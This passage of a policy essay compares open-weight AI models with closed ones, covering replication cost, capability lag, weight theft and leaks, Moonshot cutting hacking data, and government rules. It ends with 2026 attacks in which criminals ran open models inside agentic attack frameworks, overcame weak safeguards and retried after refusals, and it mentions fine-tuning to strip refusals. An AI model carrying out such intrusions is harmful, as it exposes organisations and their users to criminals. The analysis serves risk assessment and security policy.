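Vergnes's model is larger than GPT-2 and much better, with a CORE score of 0.384 against 0.257. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model of GPT-2's size would have cost Vergnes about $390 to train on the same text. The cost of training a model of that size has therefore fallen about a hundredfold since 2019, and the cost of matching GPT-2's quality has fallen nearly 900-fold, because better text and methods let a small model match a larger one.

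Falling prices alone would not quickly let a small group match a leading model. If a model cost $500 million to train and the price of matching it fell 2.5-fold a year, a group with $50,000 would have to wait about ten years. Two graduates today could therefore not replicate a leading laboratory's withheld model the way Gokaslan and Cohen replicated OpenAI's GPT-2.

### How far behind the open models are

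Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long companies that publish weights take to catch up with proprietary ones. For each major open-weight release, he counted the time from when a proprietary model on public sale first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. He used a single index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare models from different years.

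| Open-weight model | Maker | Weights public | Days behind on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. By 3 December the best open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, while the newer Fable 5.2 scored 368.

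Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier edition of its analysis gave three months. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to the models' abilities. For the same reason, Raschka's 64 days may understate Kimi's lag.

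All these gaps are much shorter than the roughly two years between June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and the release of BLOOM, the first model of that size that anyone could download. They are not much shorter than the 189 days between GPT-2's announcement and its first public replication. The larger change is that developers no longer all hold back. In the summer of 2019, the groups that had replicated GPT-2 all kept their largest copies private for a while. Moonshot and DeepSeek now publish nearly everything they build, so there is no need to estimate the chance that a single group will release its model when the others don't.

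The average also hides large differences between skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the leading open models on hacking tasks that range from novice to expert level. It put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 was three months behind on a general index, but it did far worse when government testers had it attack V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, last summer. They tested whether a model could get a program of the attacker's choosing to run. According to TechInformed, K3 succeeded on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded on 20 on average.

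Withholding a model delays the spread of some dangerous abilities for longer than a general index suggests. It is hard to say how much longer, because nobody knows when a lagging skill will catch up. K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, and its successor scored 81% about three months later.

A closed laboratory that sells access through an API may also shorten the delay that withholding its weights was meant to create, because competitors can train on its models' outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models in this way. The Decoder wrote that K3's weakness at hacking fitted the accusation. That is plausible, since a commercial model that refuses to write attacks gives a copyist few examples to learn from, but K3 would also be weak at hacking if Moonshot had simply paid little attention to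 it.

### Keeping the weights in

Open models trail the leading closed ones by about four months, by Epoch AI's average. If an intruder stole a leading closed model and posted it, the public would have a model about that good roughly four months sooner than otherwise. A thief who kept the file secret would gain the same four months, which might matter a great deal to a rival laboratory or a foreign government.

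RAND, an American research institute, published the standard study of weight theft in May 2024. It catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and defined five levels of security according to the attacker each would stop. The lowest level stops amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. RAND thought that companies could not reach the highest level without help from national security agencies. Much of its advice was to reduce the number of copies of the weights, the number of systems holding them, and the number of people with access to them.

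In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral AI leaked, as Meta's LLaMA had in 2023. An anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and testers noticed that its answers were much like those of Mistral's private models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had built by further training Llama 2.

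Mistral lost little because its newer model was better and the leaked copy was compressed. Mensch did not demand the copy's removal, and joked on the page that the user might consider giving credit. It also carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can identify where a file came from. But as with LLaMA, someone the company had trusted with the file passed it on, and a watermark or personal download link identifies a leaker only after the leak.

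A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data can leave. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits of this kind as part of tighter security for its strongest model. Large models take longer to copy. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits each its weights fill about 1.4 terabytes. At the 220 megabytes a second that Shawn Presser got from Meta's server in 2023, copying them would take under two hours. At one megabyte a second it would take 16 days, which gives somebody time to notice. These limits can't protect a model whose maker has handed out copies, which is a reason to prefer API access over gated access.

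### Removing the danger before release

Good security does not stop a rival from building an equally dangerous model and publishing it. Developers have tried to address this by agreeing on limits that nobody should cross and by making published models less dangerous.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to name the risks they would find intolerable and not to release a model if they could not keep those risks below that threshold. Meta and Mistral signed, as did the Chinese company Zhipu, which publishes the weights of its GLM models. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the 16. Each company also sets its own threshold, so the agreement would not have bound anyone in 2019, when OpenAI thought a model might be dangerous and the people copying it disagreed.

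OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025, after delaying the release twice, the second time for more safety checks. Before the release, its staff simulated a well-equipped attacker by fine-tuning the larger model to remove its refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It was somewhat better than existing open models at some biology tasks but did not greatly advance what open models could do.

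This is a great improvement on 2019, when OpenAI listed risks but measured few of them. It accounts for fine-tuning, which a test of the model as published would not. But the second comparison has the same weakness as OpenAI's staged release, because many small steps can add up to a large one. The first comparison avoids this problem because its threshold is fixed.

Moonshot changed the model itself, according to the company's account as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). It had noticed that its models got better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more training, although it had not set out to teach them this. It traced the skill to security material in its general training text and to security exercises in the later stage of training, in which a model learns by attempting tasks. For K3.1 Pro, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

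Moonshot then measured the difference by giving each model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control. A version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published version solved 81%. Moonshot also reported 33.3% for the previous Kimi and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

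Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still more than twice as good at them as its predecessor. Anyone who minded the cuts could download DeepSeek's model instead. The cuts put K3.1 Pro slightly below what the public already had, rather than slightly above it. Either way, the marginal risk was small because DeepSeek had not held back.

An attacker may also be able to restore the skill by fine-tuning. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and AISI found that filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training text from the start made it resist a good deal of later training on the subject, though the model could still use such material if someone supplied it in a request. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, after Kimi K3 had already learned from unfiltered text, so its filtering is probably easier to undo. Moonshot did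 not report trying to undo it.

Moonshot's principle for the cuts may outlast them. It does not want open weights to extend the limit of AI hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If a closed laboratory withheld a powerful hacking model, an open developer following this rule would have to wait too, because the three months count only from public release. Leahy had hoped for something like this in 2019, a habit of letting a cautious laboratory set the pace. But Moonshot made the comparison on a private test, nobody can enforce the rule, and one developer following it does not establish a norm.

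Moonshot had been less cautious earlier. The government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks, and Moonshot published the weights that month.

### Who still withholds

Companies now withhold or publish their models largely for commercial reasons. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places on an Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four. A company with the best model can charge for access and loses that business if it publishes the weights, while a company in fifth place gains users and attention by giving its model away. Most of this withholding is therefore not evidence about how dangerous the models are.

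Anthropic made the clearest exception in April 2026, when it announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but gave it only to selected organisations that maintain widely used software, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the software's maintainers should have a chance to fix them first.

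Commentators immediately recalled GPT-2, and some suggested that they had heard this warning before. The comparison was natural because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Clark is a co-founder of the company. Anthropic had more evidence to show than OpenAI did, because maintainers could check whether the software flaws were real.

EFF's 2019 objection, that nobody could use OpenAI's delay to repair anything, also does not apply to Mythos. Each flaw was in software whose maker could use the delay to fix it, whereas OpenAI's delay in 2019 gave time for a discussion with no obvious end.

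AISI estimates that an open model would match a closed one at hacking in four to seven months. Repairs take time to reach users, and publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test in which GLM 5.3, an open model from Zhipu, turned published Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders with early access to a better model therefore have a head start of some months, and they lose part of it whenever they are slow to repair a flaw.

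Meta's position is less clear. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter arguing that open source was the way forward for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, and in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised laboratory, without weights. But *Open Language Models*, a lecture given that October (Lambert, 2026), lists "Llama/Muse" among the families with open weights, and Mozilla reported in September that a major American laboratory had returned to publishing them. If Meta is publishing again, it no longer holds the place it had when Llama 3.1 came out. Raschka's highest-scoring American open-weight model in December was Amazon's, with 323 points, so either Meta's best published model is weaker than that or Meta is keeping a better one to itself.

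### What governments allow

In July 2024 the NTIA advised the US government not to restrict the publication of model weights yet. It found too little evidence that open models added enough risk to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule out restrictions on later models. It proposed that the government collect evidence, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and keep the ability to act. This policy applies the marginal-risk approach and has the same difficulty with models that have already been released.

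Other American rules have mostly covered theft and export. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply, and its AI plan that July encouraged open models. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. According to Mozilla, in the summer of 2026 Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it.

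The European Union's AI Act does not forbid publication either. Since August 2025 it has excused models under free and open licences from some of its paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models have to assess and reduce the risks whether they publish or not. The law presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train is in this group. The exemption still gives some reason to choose a free licence, but Moonshot released K3 under a restrictive one.

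No government has tried to restore the kind of restraint that OpenAI asked for in 2019. An American ban would not have affected the best open models, because they come from Chinese companies.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Three NCSC staff blamed agentic offensive frameworks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Security testers wrote these programs to probe their clients' systems. The programs let a language model plan an attack and carry it out step by step. The attackers ran them on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

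Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, a security company, described one such attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. After 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw in the organisation's database software. Loui said that criminals were using older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards were easy to overcome, and that they started again if the model refused.

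This is the first strong official evidence that open weights are helping criminals at scale, but it supports only narrow conclusions. The NCSC named two sources of models and did not say how much of the rise came from each. Without open models, some of the attackers would have bought stolen access to closed ones, as most of the criminal services that Lin and colleagues studied in 2023 did. The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited only known weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its judgement that the tools gave the typical attacker "no new capability".

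A test of marginal risk that covered only new abilities would therefore have found nothing, because the change was in the price and speed of attacks. An attacker who can test every target for a few dollars will find the vulnerable ones, including organisations that were never worth a skilled person's time. OpenAI had raised the same concern in 2019, when it warned of deceptive text at scale.

None of this harm came directly from the two earlier releases. GPT-2 could not have planned an attack on a database, and neither could LLaMA as Meta trained it. The models in the 2026 attacks came from companies that chose to publish them, three years or more after the leak. The leak may have contributed indirectly by hurrying Meta towards open release, which others then followed, but Chinese companies had their own reasons to publish that did not depend on the leak.

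The attacks are stronger evidence against an argument that people drew from the two episodes. In 2023 Presser inferred that LLaMA would be harmless because GPT-2 had been, and he was about right, though he also allowed that the technology might become dangerous within ten years. Three and a half years later the NCSC found criminals using open models that no one can withdraw, though most victims could have stopped the attacks.
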